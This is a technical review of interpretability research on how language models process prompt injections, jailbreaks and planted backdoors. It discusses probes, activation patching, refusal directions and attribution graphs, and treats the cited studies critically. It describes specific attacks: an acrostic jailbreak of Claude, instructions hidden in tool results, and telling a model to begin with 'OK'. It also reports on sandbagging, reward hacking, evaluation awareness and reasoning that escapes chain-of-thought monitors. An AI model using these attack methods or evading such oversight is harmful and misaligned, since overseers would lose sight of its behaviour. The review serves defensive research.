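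The training data consisted of 418,110 clean examples and the same number with an injected instruction. All the injected instructions were harmless, such as trivia questions and translation tasks. The test data contained jailbreaks, harmful requests and coding tasks, none of which appeared in training. The probe's AUROC at the best layer was above 0.99 on all six models, which had 3.8 to 70 billion parameters. The probe could not have learned to recognise harmful vocabulary, because the training data contained none.

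The method's score fell to 0.934 on about 13,000 private examples with longer documents, program code and subtler injections, but rose to 0.989 after retraining on similar material. Kawasaki and Lee's own activation classifiers generalised much worse. They scored 0.87 to 0.99 on material like their training data but averaged 0.58 on other datasets. They used last-layer activations without subtracting a baseline and had far fewer training examples, and either difference could explain the gap.

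### What an accurate detector may have learned

A probe uses whatever separates its two sets of examples. A hypothetical team collects 1,000 jailbreaks, mostly long role-play scenarios, and 1,000 ordinary requests, mostly a sentence or two. 950 of the jailbreaks and 50 of the ordinary requests are longer than 200 tokens. The activation at the last token contains information about that token's position, and the probe learns to flag any prompt over 200 tokens. It correctly classifies 950 jailbreaks and 950 ordinary requests, for an accuracy of 95%.

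The team then tries 100 short jailbreaks and 100 long, ordinary requests, such as a question about a pasted tenancy agreement. The probe gets all 200 wrong. If the team instead pairs each jailbreak with an ordinary request of the same length, the probe classifies both prompts in each pair the same way, so its accuracy is exactly 50%. The probe had found a real and repeatable internal difference in prompt length, which can't explain jailbreaks.

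Abdelnabi and colleagues guarded against this mistake. Their poisoned training examples tended to be longer than the clean ones, so they took the clean test examples from a collection of documents that usually have several paragraphs. A probe that associated length with attacks would have done badly on these examples. They also ran three matched tests on a model with 3.8 billion parameters. In one, the user's task and the injected task were both translations, in the same format. In another, both were questions about the same paragraph, so there was no sudden change of topic. The AUROC reached 0.999 in each test.

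The third test was harder because the clean documents now contained the same questions as the poisoned ones, but as part of the prose, as when an article raises the question of France's capital and then answers it. Scores at two early layers fell to 0.62 and 0.58, while a later layer still reached 0.997. The later layers evidently distinguish a question addressed to the model from one merely mentioned in the text. Phrasing still differs between the two, and Abdelnabi and colleagues leave open whether the activations reflect the meaning of a task or only structural features of the text.

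Another experiment suggests that the signal depends on more than the document's wording. The researchers asked a model to summarise 1,000 recorded chatbot conversations, which are full of requests from the original users. They used a second detector, which measures how far the model has moved from its state before reading. Clean documents averaged 0.55 and poisoned ones 1.57. The conversations averaged 1.15 when the prompt simply asked for a summary, but 0.54, about the same as clean documents, when it insisted that the model ignore all requests inside them. The conversations were identical, so the drop must come from the change in the user's prompt. The firmer prompt was also longer and put markers around the conversation, so the order to ignore requests may not be the only reason.

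### Jailbreaks across layers and models

In *Jailbreaking Leaves a Trace*, Kadali and Papalexakis (2026) looked for a comparable signal in jailbreaks. They studied eight models, including three base models trained only to continue text, three versions trained to follow instructions, a Llama model whose ability to refuse had been removed, and Mamba, whose architecture has no attention heads.

For each layer, the study stacked the activations of all prompts into a three-dimensional array, indexed by prompt, token position and position within the activation vector. It then broke the array down into 20 recurring patterns and described each prompt by how strongly it showed each one. A simple classifier used these 20 values to separate jailbreaks from ordinary prompts. The study repeated the process with the outputs of the attention heads.

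Kadali and Papalexakis measured the result with the F1 score,

$$F_1 = \frac{2PR}{P + R}$$

where $P$ is the share of alarms that are correct and $R$ is the share of jailbreaks that the classifier catches. A detector that catches 90% of jailbreaks, but whose alarms are right only 60% of the time, has an F1 of 0.72. The paper plots the score layer by layer and describes it as consistently high in all eight models. Separation was already reliable in early layers, which Kadali and Papalexakis interpret as a sign that the model encodes adversarial intent soon after the input enters it.

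A simpler explanation is that the classifier can separate jailbreaks from other prompts because they are an unusual kind of text. The paper does not describe matching the prompts for length or topic, and one would expect differences in vocabulary and format to show up in early layers. The base models' activations also separate the two kinds of prompt. Nobody trained these models to refuse, so the classifier cannot be detecting the defeat of a safeguard in them.

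The paper also compares attention in the three instruction-following models. For each kind of prompt, it averages the attention weights over all heads and prompts, then subtracts one average from the other. The differences are confined to certain areas of the resulting map, which Kadali and Papalexakis take as evidence that jailbreaks redirect attention to particular tokens without disrupting it everywhere. They caution that attention alone does not encode semantic content. The maps also line prompts up by token position, so shorter prompts need padding. If the jailbreaks were longer on average, part of the difference could come from comparing text with padding.

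Kadali and Papalexakis used separability to decide where to intervene in the Llama model that could no longer refuse, though they do not treat it as proof that a layer causes the jailbreak. For each prompt, they skipped the layers at which the classifier gave a jailbreak probability above 0.7. This stopped 78 of 100 jailbreaks, while 94 of 100 ordinary prompts still got a proper answer. Skipping only attention components stopped 61 of the jailbreaks.

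These figures are weaker evidence about mechanism than they seem, because garbled and truncated answers to jailbreaks counted as successes. The method also skips layers only where the classifier flags a problem, so the model may have answered many ordinary prompts well because it ran almost unchanged on them. Skipping the same layers on ordinary prompts would have shown whether the intervention removes something specific to jailbreaks or just breaks the model. Narrower interventions, such as those on the direction associated with refusal, avoid some of this ambiguity.

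### The shape of a cloud of activations

Probes look for a direction that separates two sets of activations. In *The Shape of Adversarial Influence* (ICLR 2026), Fay, García-Redondo and colleagues instead studied how the activations in each set are arranged relative to one another. They used persistent homology, a mathematical method for describing the shape of a cloud of points. Each point is the last-token activation of one prompt.

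The method connects any two points within a certain distance of each other, then gradually increases that distance. Separate points merge into clusters. Some connected points form a loop around an empty space, which fills in once the distance is large enough to bridge it. For example, four points at the corners of a square with sides of 1 merge into a loop at a distance of 1. At about 1.41, the diagonals connect and the loop fills in. If the sides were 10, the points would merge at 10 and the loop would last until about 14.1, so late merging means that the points are far apart.

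Fay and colleagues compared clean prompts with prompts containing injected instructions in six models, using samples of 4,096 activations. The most consistent finding was that activations were more spread out under injection, merging later on average in all six models. Loops also lasted longer, except in the final layer of one model. There were usually fewer loops, but one model had more in its final layer, and the largest model showed no consistent pattern. The researchers call this combination "topological compression", meaning that the shape becomes simpler even though the points move apart.

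A classifier using these measurements perfectly distinguished clean samples from injected ones. However, each sample contained thousands of prompts, and small average differences are easy to detect in samples of that size. The result therefore does not show that the method can judge a single prompt.

The choice of prompts is a bigger problem. The prompts come from Abdelnabi and colleagues' test set, which takes its clean documents from one question-answering collection and most of its poisoned documents from another. This was not a problem in the original study, because the probe had been trained on a single collection and could not have learned to associate either source with attacks. But Fay and colleagues both trained and tested their classifier on this set, so the two shapes may partly reflect differences between the two collections. Injection could also spread the activations simply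 because it adds a second task to every prompt, and those tasks range from coding to harmful questions.

A smaller check compared attack emails with 100 clean counterparts written by a language model. It found four loops for the attack emails and 12 for the clean ones. But the attack cloud began with fewer separate points (50, compared with 64 for the clean cloud), which would tend to produce fewer loops anyway.

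The second half of the study concerns sandbagging, in which a model performs worse than it can. Fay and colleagues trained two models to answer questions wrongly unless the prompt contained a password. In the Llama model, loops formed later in the underperforming state at all five layers measured, as they generally had under injection. In the Mistral model, they formed later at the first two of the measured layers but earlier at the other three. The underperforming state had fewer loops in nine of the ten comparisons, so the number of loops is a better candidate for a shared signature than the spread of the points. But the evidence does not support the paper's broader claim of a consistent signature across both attacks. The prompts also differed in whether they contained the password, so the two states differed in their text as well as in the model's behaviour.

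Tsai, Subramanian and colleagues (2026), in *The Shape of Vulnerability*, also report topological compression, but mean something different by the term. They treated the tokens of a prompt as points, placing tokens closer together when the attention weights between them were stronger. Adding a hostile prefix made loops shorter-lived, whereas Fay and colleagues found longer-lived ones. The results do not contradict each other, because Fay and colleagues' result describes many prompts rather than the tokens within one. Tsai and colleagues had only 20 samples per condition, and the prefix made their hostile prompts longer than the ordinary ones. Most of their models, including BERT, do not write answers, so a changed shape in those models cannot explain why an attack succeeded.

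### Detecting an attack and explaining its success

A model does not always follow an injected instruction. Explaining why an attack worked therefore requires comparing successful attacks with failed ones, but most of the comparisons above are between attacks and ordinary text.

Hung and colleagues come closest to offering such an explanation. They compared several kinds of injection on the Llama model, from a bare instruction added to the text to combinations that also fake a completed answer and tell the model to ignore its earlier task. The kinds that succeeded more often left less attention on the user's instruction, and the researchers conclude that this shift in attention is why models follow injected instructions. But the more elaborate attacks also contain more text and more forceful wording, which could both draw attention and make the model follow the injection, without the shift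 in attention being the cause. A more direct test would take attacks of a single kind and check whether the focus score was lower when the model followed the injected instruction.

Abdelnabi and colleagues ran a test of this sort on task drift. They let the models answer the poisoned prompts and had GPT-4 judge whether each model had carried out the injected task, refused it or not reacted to it. The distance from the starting state was similar in all three cases. This helps security teams, because the detector flags an injection whether or not the attack works. But the distance doesn't explain why some attacks succeed, since a similar internal change precedes both obedience and refusal.

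The researchers generated only one answer per prompt, and they note that an attack that failed might have worked on another attempt. Language models usually pick each token partly at random, so a model given the same prompt twice may obey the attack in one run and not in the other. The activations at the end of the prompt are the same in both runs, so they can help explain how likely the model was to obey, but not why it obeyed in only one of them.

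Fay and colleagues did find a difference related to the outcome. They measured how far each activation's 30 nearest neighbours varied in more than one main direction. In the middle layers of a Llama model, this variation was higher than on clean prompts when the model carried out the injected task, and lower when it refused. They suggest that the model uses extra capacity for instructions it is going to follow, but the variation was also higher when the model ignored the injected task. The measure may therefore help to explain refusal, but it does not distinguish successful attacks from ones the model ignored.

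## Explaining by intervention: changing an activation and watching the output

The language-switching models in *LLM Forensics* show that part of a network can respond reliably to a trigger without playing any role in what the trigger does. The models are from Gaperon, an English-French family whose developers planted harmless backdoors in them. Three Latin words make the models continue an English text in French, and three others make them continue it in German. *LLM Forensics* used sparse autoencoders, networks that rewrite each activation as a sum of a few directions, called features, from a large learned set.

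In the 8-billion-parameter model, a feature in the attention output of layer 15 perfectly separated prompts containing the French trigger from control texts. But removing the features selected there did not reduce how often the model continued triggered prompts in French, and adding one to ordinary prompts produced French only 1% of the time. In the residual stream at the same layer, removing the selected features cut the rate of French continuations from 82% to 3%, and adding one to ordinary prompts produced French 89% of the time. The residual-stream figures are the best from many training runs, but the attention features came from the same kind of search.

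Comparing activations alone would have given an investigator no reason to prefer one set of features to the other. A trigger changes many activations at once. Some changes lead to the French text, some are side effects, and some reflect a switch to French that earlier layers have already made. Changing one activation at a time and watching the output can distinguish these kinds of change. In the last layer of the same model, the best French feature was active on 95% of triggered prompts, but removing the features selected there did not lower the French share.

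Knowing what a feature seems to represent may not be enough to predict how suppressing it will change the output. Anthropic's *Circuits Updates* (2026), a set of preliminary notes, describes two features that were active when a model was asked for the colour of grass. Both seemed to stand for "green", but suppressing one changed the answer to "red", while suppressing the other had no effect. The second feature turned out to concern the numeric codes that programmers use for colours, and suppressing it did change the answer when the model was asked about the code for green.

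Anthropic assembled ten groups of such look-alikes and asked Claude Opus 4.7 to predict which member of each group would change the answer. Scores ran on a scale where 0 is perfect and guessing averages 0.5. Given the texts that activate each feature and the words it promotes, the model scored 0.446. Adding information about the later features that each one connects to improved the score to 0.355, which is still poor. For now, the reliable way to find out whether a feature matters on a given prompt is to change it and see whether the answer changes.

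### From mediation analysis to causal tracing

The idea comes from statistics. A drug may prevent heart attacks by lowering blood pressure, which would make blood pressure a mediator, or it may work in some other way. The ideal test would give patients the drug while holding their blood pressure at its untreated level. Doctors can rarely do that, but anyone with a network's weights can do the equivalent by changing the input while holding an activation at its original value. *Causal Mediation Analysis for Interpreting Neural NLP* (Vig, Gehrmann and colleagues, 2020) used this method to study gender bias, treating neurons and attention heads as mediators between a model's input and its output.

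*Locating and Editing Factual Associations in GPT* (Meng, Bau and colleagues, 2022) applied a version called causal tracing to factual knowledge. *Editing Common Sense in Transformers* (2023) summarises the method as three runs. The first is an ordinary run on a sentence that the model completes correctly. The second adds random noise to the words that name the sentence's subject, which makes the right answer less likely. The third keeps the noise but restores one activation from the first run. If the right answer becomes likely again, that activation carried information the model needed.

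Random noise is a risky baseline, however. In *Language-Switching Triggers Take a Latent Detour Through Language Models*, Kulumba, Antoun and colleagues (2026) replaced Gaperon's French trigger with noise and found that the model wrote repeated characters, code fragments or web-page tags in six of ten test cases. Restoring the activation at layer 3 then recovered only 1% of the preference for French, compared with 47% when common English words replaced the trigger. From layer 7 onwards the two methods agreed to within about three percentage points, so the choice of baseline mattered most for locating where the trigger first takes effect. Researchers now usually patch between two ordinary inputs instead.

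### Patching in both directions

Suppose an investigator suspects that one attention head carries a trigger's effect. The procedure has four steps:

1. Run the model on the baseline input and on the triggered input, and record the head's activation in each.
2. Measure how strongly the model prefers the triggered answer to the ordinary one in each run.
3. Run the baseline input again, but overwrite the head's activation with the one from the triggered run, let all later layers recompute, and measure the preference.
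4. Do the reverse, with the baseline activation in the triggered run.

The usual measure of a model's preference between two possible next tokens is the logit difference. A logit is the score the model gives a token before softmax turns the scores into probabilities. A difference of 1 makes one token about 2.7 times as likely as the other.

| Run | Preference for the triggered answer | Effect of the patch |
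|---|---|---|
| Baseline input | −2 | – |
| Baseline input, head's triggered activation | +1 | 0.50 |
| Triggered input, head's baseline activation | +3 | 0.17 |
| Triggered input | +4 | – |

To compare heads, researchers divide each change by the full gap between the two unpatched runs, which is 6 here. If $p$ is the preference, inserting the triggered activation has the effect

$$E_{\text{insert}} = \frac{p_{\text{patched}} - p_{\text{baseline}}}{p_{\text{triggered}} - p_{\text{baseline}}} = \frac{1 - (-2)}{4 - (-2)} = 0.5$$

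and removing it has the effect

$$E_{\text{remove}} = \frac{p_{\text{triggered}} - p_{\text{patched}}}{p_{\text{triggered}} - p_{\text{baseline}}} = \frac{4 - 3}{4 - (-2)} \approx 0.17$$

The two results suggest very different things about the head. Inserting its triggered activation on the baseline input is enough to make the triggered answer the more likely one, but removing that activation on the triggered input has little effect, since the triggered answer is still about 20 times as likely as the ordinary one.

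Insertion tests whether an activation is sufficient to produce the behaviour, and removal tests whether it is necessary, as *How to use and interpret activation patching* explains. Neither result implies the other. If a response requires two heads together, removing either one stops it, but inserting either one alone does nothing. If either head is enough, inserting one produces the response, but removing one changes nothing. An investigator who patches in only one direction can therefore miss every head involved. (In the literature, insertion is often called "denoising" and removal "noising". The run that shows the behaviour is the "clean" one, so in research on backdoors the clean run may be the one with the trigger.)

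Gaperon's German backdoor is a real example of an effect that appears only when features are removed. In one of the best runs, removing the selected features reduced the share of triggered prompts continued in German from 92% to zero. When the researchers tested the model layer by layer, adding one of these features to ordinary prompts never produced German more than 1% of the time. They suggest this is because the model had seen too little German in training. But adding a feature from an autoencoder trained on text without the trigger made the model continue ordinary prompts in German 93% of the time, so it is more likely that the trigger's features aren't enough on their own.

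### Self-repair

In the worked example, the head has more effect when inserted than when removed, which may be because another head acts as a backup. Suppose the first head adds 3 to the preference and other components add another 3, raising it from −2 to +4. The backup head adds 2 only when the first head's output is missing. Removing the first head then takes away 3 but the backup adds 2, so the preference falls only from +4 to +3. Inserting the first head's activation on the baseline input adds the full 3.

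*Interpretability in the Wild* (2022) found heads like this in GPT-2 small, an early OpenAI model. In sentences like the one about John, Mary and the bottle of milk, certain heads copy the name "Mary" to the output. Disabling them caused other heads that normally did not copy the name to start copying it.

When a component is removed, later components often compensate for it. In *Explorations of Self-Repair in Language Models*, Rushing and Nanda (2024) measured this effect, called self-repair, on ordinary text in models of several families and sizes. They calculated how much each head directly added to the score of the correct next token, then replaced the head's output with its output on unrelated text and measured how far the score fell. If a head adds 0.5 and the score falls by only 0.2, self-repair accounts for the other 0.3. Many heads in later layers showed self-repair, but the amount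 varied greatly from token to token, and sometimes the score even rose.

Self-repair can also happen without a backup doing what the removed head did. Transformers divide the residual stream by a measure of its size before producing the output. Removing a head tends to make the stream smaller, so the division enlarges whatever remains. Rushing and Nanda attribute up to about 30% of self-repair to this effect.

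Another cause is erasure, in which a later layer partly cancels what an earlier head adds. If the head adds 3 and the later layer subtracts 2 in response, removing the head also removes the subtraction, and the preference falls by only 1. But if the later layer did the same on the baseline input, insertion would also add only 1, and both effects would be 0.17. The gap between 0.5 and 0.17 therefore fits a backup better than erasure.

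The direct test is to remove the first head while holding the suspected backup at the output it had in the unpatched triggered run. If the preference falls to +1, the head's effect under removal is also 0.5, and the backup accounts for the whole gap.

*What Can Activation Patching Actually Establish?* (Kadu, Kalyanasundaram and Krishnan, 2026) shows how much an investigator can miss by patching components one at a time. Suppose the preference is an unknown polynomial of degree at most three in the outputs of two heads, and the second head's output depends linearly on the first's. The polynomial has 10 coefficients, but single patches can determine only seven independent combinations of them. With five heads, single patches determine 16 out of 56. Patching several heads together can determine the remaining combinations.

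In trained models, where connections are less tidy, the evidence about some interactions was weak rather than absent. Kadu and colleagues also tested two connected heads in the GPT-2 circuit that picks out "Mary". Changing the earlier head altered the later one's effect by only 2.62% of its typical size in the median run, so single measurements carried over well there. They regard this result as exploratory.

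### Triggers that reuse ordinary language heads

Lasnier, Antoun and colleagues (2026), in *Language Triggers Hijack Language Circuits*, used patching to test whether a backdoor relies on new components or on ones the model already uses. They studied Gaperon models with 1, 8 and 24 billion parameters. For each Latin trigger, they wrote ten fake Latin triggers with the same number of tokens per word, so that the baseline matched the triggered input in length and style.

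The researchers used 1,000 English passages, which another model translated into French, German, Italian and Spanish. To find trigger heads, they gave the model the English opening of a passage followed by a fake trigger. They overwrote one head at a time with its average activation under the real trigger, and measured how much more likely the first token of the French or German continuation became. To find language heads, they left out the triggers and patched activations from runs with, say, a French opening into runs with an English one. They kept the ten strongest heads from each search.

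The overlap between two sets is commonly expressed as the Jaccard index, the number of members they share divided by the number of different members in total:

$$J(A,B) = \frac{|A \cap B|}{|A \cup B|}$$

Across the three models, Lasnier and colleagues compared sets of ten trigger heads and ten language heads for the same language. The Jaccard index between them ranged from 0.18 (three shared heads out of 17 distinct ones) to 0.43 (six out of 14). In the 8-billion-parameter model, it was 0.33 for French and 0.43 for German. Two random sets of ten would average below 0.01.

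Lasnier and colleagues conclude that the triggers take over components the model already uses to set its output language, rather than forming their own circuits. Largely the same language heads emerged for Italian and Spanish, which have no triggers in these models, so the heads are not a product of the poisoned training.

The comparison with random sets favours this conclusion, because some heads may influence the next token in almost any task and would then appear in both searches. Heads for an unrelated behaviour, such as switching from prose to code, would have been a stricter control. The head with the most overlap in each model generally produced similar output under a trigger and under ordinary text in the same language, but not across languages. This partly answers the objection by suggesting that the head's role is specific to language. However, between four and seven of the ten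 trigger heads were not among the top language heads, so "reuse" describes only part of the mechanism.

The researchers also removed the shared heads. This made German continuations harder for the model to predict than removing the same number of random heads did, both with the trigger and in ordinary German text. In the two larger models, it barely affected French continuations. Lasnier and colleagues suggest that these models, which saw a great deal of French in training, have redundant mechanisms for producing it. That would match the worked example, where inserting a head's activation has a clear effect but removing it does not.

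A scanner that looks for abnormal activations may miss a backdoor that works through normal components. Deleting those components would also damage the model's handling of ordinary German.

Kulumba and colleagues, from the same group, traced the French trigger through the 8-billion-parameter model in more detail. Attention heads in layers 3 to 7 gather information from the trigger's tokens into the last position, and no single head accounts for more than about 3% of the effect. The small network in the final layer then uses this information to make French output more likely, and accounts for about 63% of the effect.

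In between, the signal is hard to recognise. Probes trained to distinguish French from English text classified the triggered activations as English through most of the middle and later layers, even though those activations already contained the information that would produce French. Kulumba and colleagues suggest that the signal lies at right angles to the model's usual direction for French, but they also found that this direction is poorly defined in those layers. The failure of the probes is the firmer result, and it means that the trigger uses language components at some points in the network without its signal resembling French throughout.

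Replacing the activation at the last position, one layer at a time, removed about 95% of the trigger's effect at each layer tested with ordinary words as the baseline. This is weaker evidence than it appears, because the model predicts its next token from that position, so replacing everything there can disrupt any behaviour. Corrupting the activation sometimes made the model produce nonsense.

### Refusal as a direction

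In the best-known result of this kind, Arditi and colleagues reported in 2024 that a single direction in a chat model's activations governed whether it refused harmful requests. Intervening along this direction changed how often the models refused. The finding was influential because a complicated behaviour, produced by extensive safety training, appeared to depend on a single direction.

Later work found more than one direction that controls refusal. *The Geometry of Refusal in Large Language Models* (2025) found regions of such directions, with up to five independent dimensions in every model tested. In *There Is More to Refusal in Large Language Models* (2026), Joad, Hawasly and colleagues derived 11 directions from different kinds of refusal, such as declining hate speech, asking for missing information, or pointing out that the model can't do something. Most pairs of these directions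 had a cosine similarity of 0.4 to 0.6, and some were almost at right angles.

Strengthening any of the 11 directions nevertheless had much the same effect: the model refused more of the harmful requests, but also more of the harmless ones. The choice of direction mainly affected how it refused, for instance by citing a policy or by asking for clarification. Because all 11 directions change the behaviour, changing it by strengthening one of them does not show that the model uses that particular direction when it refuses on its own. Joad and colleagues do not present their interventions as proof of causal mediation.

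According to *Minionese* (2026), which reviews this research, Zhao and colleagues found in 2025 that models represent the harmfulness of a request separately from the decision to refuse it. A jailbreak can therefore suppress the refusal while the model still represents the request as harmful. When a model complies with a harmful request, it may have failed to represent the harm, or it may have represented the harm but not refused, and these two failures call for different repairs.

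### Attribution graphs

Patching shows that a component matters, but not what information it carries. Researchers use attribution graphs to try to show both. To build one, they first train a substitute, called a transcoder, for the small network in each layer. That network's individual neurons often respond to many unrelated things. The transcoder imitates the network using features, only a few of which are active at a time. People can often label a feature by looking at the texts that activate it.

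The substitutes are imperfect, so researchers add an error term for each layer and position, equal to whatever the transcoder got wrong. The resulting replacement model gives exactly the same output as the original, but only on that one input, as *Latent Planning Emerges with Scale* (2026) explains. They also freeze the attention weights and the rescaling factors at their values on this input. Everything that remains is linear, so the influence of one feature on another is a simple product. In the notation of *Circuit Tracing in Vision-Language Models* (2026),

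$$A_{s \to t} = a_s \, w_{s \to t}$$

where $a_s$ is the activation of the source feature and $w_{s \to t}$ is the strength of its connection to the target. A feature with an activation of 3 and a connection of 0.5 contributes 1.5. The graph links the input tokens, the active features, the errors and the possible output tokens by these contributions. An investigator follows the strongest links back from the output, forms a hypothesis, and then changes the features concerned to see whether the output changes as predicted.

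Lindsey, Gurnee and colleagues (2025), in *On the Biology of a Large Language Model*, applied the method to a jailbreak of Anthropic's Claude 3.5 Haiku. The prompt contained harmless words whose first letters spelled a dangerous one, with an instruction to put that word together and explain how to make the thing it named. In the graph, separate paths carried the letters to the output, and nothing combined them into the dangerous idea before the model had written the word out. The model then began to comply and refused only when it started a new sentence. The researchers attribute this delay to the model's tendency to finish a grammatical sentence. This explanation identifies two separate moments at which the safeguard failed, which is far more specific than saying that the activations differed from those on ordinary prompts.

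There are few independent checks on whether such graphs are right. Goodfire's *Replicating Circuit Tracing for a Simple Known Mechanism* tested the method on a task that researchers had already partly worked out, in which GPT-2 small completes "The war lasted from the year 1711 to 17" with a later year. The graph contained features that promote larger numbers, but some were barely affected by the starting year and would promote 62 even when that year ended in 90. Others worked only for a narrow range of years. The graph came from a single prompt, which may explain some of the mismatch.

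Freezing the attention weights is a serious limitation for work on prompt injection. Hung and colleagues trace successful injections to a shift of attention away from the user's instruction. A graph that takes the attention weights as given can show what information the heads moved, but not why they attended to the injected text.

### An injection in Qwen3

Zenity Labs' *Interpreting Jailbreaks and Prompt Injections with Attribution Graphs* applies the method to small open models. In one example, Qwen3-4B, a Chinese model with 4 billion parameters, was given a document with an instruction to explain what happened in Tiananmen Square and to start with "OK". The model refused when asked directly. When the instruction was in the document, it avoided discussing the events but did not refuse outright. The most likely first tokens were "OK" and "I", the word that begins its refusals.

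The graph contained features that Zenity labelled as agreement, regret, and unethical or illegal matters. Tripling the activation of the "regret" group produced an outright refusal. Doubling the activation of five features at the point where the injected text mentions "OK" produced a full answer. This supports the idea that the opening word the model is told to use helps determine whether it complies.

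Two scores indicate how much of a graph is readable. Completeness is the average share of each node's incoming influence that comes from features or input tokens instead of errors, weighted toward the nodes that matter most to the output. The replacement score is stricter because it counts only influence that travels from input to output without passing through an error node. Zenity's graph scored 0.87 for completeness and 0.45 for replacement. These scores are compatible because small losses accumulate, so if 87% of the influence is readable at each step, only about 43% remains readable after six steps.

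Newer transcoders still have this problem. *Cross-Layer TopK* (2026) reports that its best design scores 0.90 for completeness and 0.62 for replacement, though on different prompts. The replacement score means that more than a third of the influence passes through errors at some point.

Zenity Labs' *Tools of the Trade* examines Qwen3-1.7B as an agent that uses software tools, with an injected instruction hidden in a tool's result. In the first case, the graph traced the malicious tool call back to a legitimate one earlier in the conversation, which suggested that the model was repeating a pattern. But all 544 prompts in the test set contained an earlier tool call, and the attack worked on only some of them. Repetition may be part of the mechanism, but it cannot explain why only some attacks succeed.

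In a later case, which was close to a minimal pair, the injected instruction worked when a web browser tool returned a single field of text, but failed when the result also had a field called "title". With the title present, a feature that promotes the word "I" was strongly active, and reversing it restored the malicious tool call. Editing the tool's result had established that the title mattered, and the intervention had established that the feature affected the output. Zenity then looked for the link between the title and the feature, but could not trace it because much of the feature's input came from error nodes. The feature's effect on the output is the least informative step, since a feature that promotes "I" would be expected to affect whether the answer starts with "I".

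One jailbreak example in Zenity Labs' *Appendix* to the first study has the same structure as a backup head. Reversing either of two features alone left the model's refusal in place, but reversing both changed the answer. An investigator who tested the features one by one would have dismissed them both. The appendix also warns that a feature can flip the output without being part of the real path, because it may only point in a similar direction to something hidden in an error node.

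Zenity chose the strength of each intervention by hand. In one case it arrived at a factor of 1.2 by trial and error, because larger values made the output unintelligible. In the first tool-use case, two features active around the word "email" appeared to promote the malicious call. Multiplying their activations by 4 lowered the probability of a tool call from 76.2% to 38.1%, but multiplying them by −3 also lowered it, to 45.7%. If the features promoted the call, strengthening and reversing them should have had opposite effects. More likely, any large change at that point disturbs the model. Zenity could have tested this by making equally large changes to unrelated features.

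## Explaining by reading internal states in words

Researchers need a hypothesis before they can test it with an intervention. Zenity formed its hypotheses by labelling features and following the strongest links in a graph, which is slow and depends on what the transcoder has learned. Other methods translate activations into words more directly. The strongest argument for them is that a model may represent something relevant to its behaviour that never appears in its output.

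Such cases are probably becoming more common. Developers often monitor a model by reading its chain of thought, the reasoning text it writes before it answers or acts. *How AI systems are becoming harder to monitor* (2026), from the UK government's AI Security Institute (AISI), reports that several of the properties that make monitoring possible are weakening. The accompanying technical report, *Evidence & Trends in AI Monitorability* (Taylor, Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues, 2026), finds that some are weakening faster than the institute expected.

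One of the institute's tests measured how hard a maths problem a model can solve without writing out any working. According to 凤凰网科技's *AI学会"心算"还能躲监控？* (2026), a Chinese news report on the study, OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra solved problems that would take a strong competition student about 40 minutes, while earlier models managed only six-minute problems. In *What affects chain-of-thought monitorability across the model lifecycle?* (2026), Pachocki and colleagues expect chains of thought to become less useful for monitoring. In their experiments at OpenAI, models that were better at predicting text also reasoned better without writing. An innocent-looking chain of thought is weaker evidence than it used to be, though none of this shows that models hide plans in ordinary use.

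### Training a probe

A probe gives the shortest possible description of an activation: how strongly it shows one property that the researchers chose in advance. To train one, they find a direction $w$ that separates activations on inputs with the property from activations on inputs without it, either by taking the difference of means or by letting an algorithm adjust $w$ until it makes few mistakes. The model itself doesn't change. A text of $T$ tokens with activations $a_1, \dots, a_T$ gets the score

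$$s = \frac{1}{T}\sum_{t=1}^{T} w \cdot a_t$$

and the probe flags the text if $s$ is above a threshold.

Averaging scores across tokens can hide a brief signal. If one token in 200 scores 10 and the rest score 0, the average is 0.05. Using the highest score instead gives 10, but then a single odd token is enough to flag a harmless text.

Nguyen, Hoang and colleagues (2025), in *Probing Evaluation Awareness of Language Models*, trained 480 probes on a Llama model with 70 billion parameters, one for each of six training sets at each of 80 layers. They eventually preferred a simple training set of questions, such as whether the model was aware of being evaluated, each followed once by "yes" and once by "no". The probe direction was the difference between the mean activations at the two answers.

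On a separate test set, this probe had an AUROC of 0.816, where guessing gives 0.5. The researchers compared it with several cruder classifiers.

| Classifier | AUROC |
|---|---|
| Evaluation-awareness probe | 0.816 |
| Probe trained only on "yes" against "no" | 0.682 |
| Number of special characters | 0.598 |
| Prompt length | 0.584 |
| Random direction | 0.517 |

The second row is the most informative control. A probe that had learned nothing about evaluation still scored well above chance, so part of the 0.816 may have little to do with evaluation. Nguyen and colleagues also chose the best layer on the same test set they used to report the score, so the score is somewhat optimistic. They did not test vocabulary, which alone separated the two classes almost perfectly in the test set Noël examined.

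The researchers applied the probe to prompts from four tests of deception. It classified 100% of the prompts in an insider-trading test as test-like, 94% in a sandbagging test and 81% in a role-playing test, but only 37% in a fourth test, whose prompts were shorter and more realistic. Prompts that looked like tests tended to have more formatting, and some maths questions from real users looked like tests too. The probe may be responding only to format, or the model may have correctly inferred from the format that it is probably being tested, and the score doesn't show which.

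### Probes for reward hacking

Reward hacking means getting a high score on a task by a shortcut that defeats its purpose, such as finding the answer key. Goodfire's *Models know when they're reward hacking* (2026) reports that three open models did this in 50% to 96% of runs on agent tasks, depending on the model and benchmark. Goodfire sells interpretability tools, so it has a commercial interest in showing that probes work. The paper's examples of hacking are also broad, and include copying a memorised solution after being told to solve the problem independently.

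To find an internal signal, Goodfire took the difference of means on simple artificial coding examples. It then searched internet text for the passages that most strongly activated the resulting direction. One was about computer chips designed to be fast only in speed tests. Another described a program that hid information in an image to cheat on its task. A direction that captured only a quirk of the coding examples would be unlikely to activate on these passages, so they are good evidence that the direction is related to gaming a measure.

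But those passages only describe cheating, so a probe based on this direction could raise a false alarm when an agent reads or writes about the subject. Goodfire reports that its probes catch cases missed by monitors that read the chain of thought, but how useful this is depends on how many false alarms the probes also raise. Suppose a probe catches 90% of hacks and wrongly flags 5% of honest runs. About 95% of its alarms are correct if half of all runs contain a hack, but fewer than 2% are correct if only one run in 1,000 does.

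### The template lens

A probe answers only the question that its training examples pose. The template lens can look for any word that is common enough in ordinary text. For each word, the investigator collects many passages that contain it and averages the model's activations at the position just before it. This average is the word's template. The investigator then measures how closely a new activation $a$ resembles the template $m_w$ of each word $w$, for instance by cosine similarity:

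$$\text{similarity}(a, w) = \frac{a \cdot m_w}{\lVert a \rVert \, \lVert m_w \rVert}$$

Suppose each activation had only two numbers, and the templates were (4, 1) for "fake" and (1, 4) for "real". An activation of (3, 1) would have a cosine similarity of 0.997 to the "fake" template and 0.54 to the "real" one. If a model had this activation while attacking a server, and neither word appeared in the transcript, the result would suggest that the model represents the server as part of a simulation.

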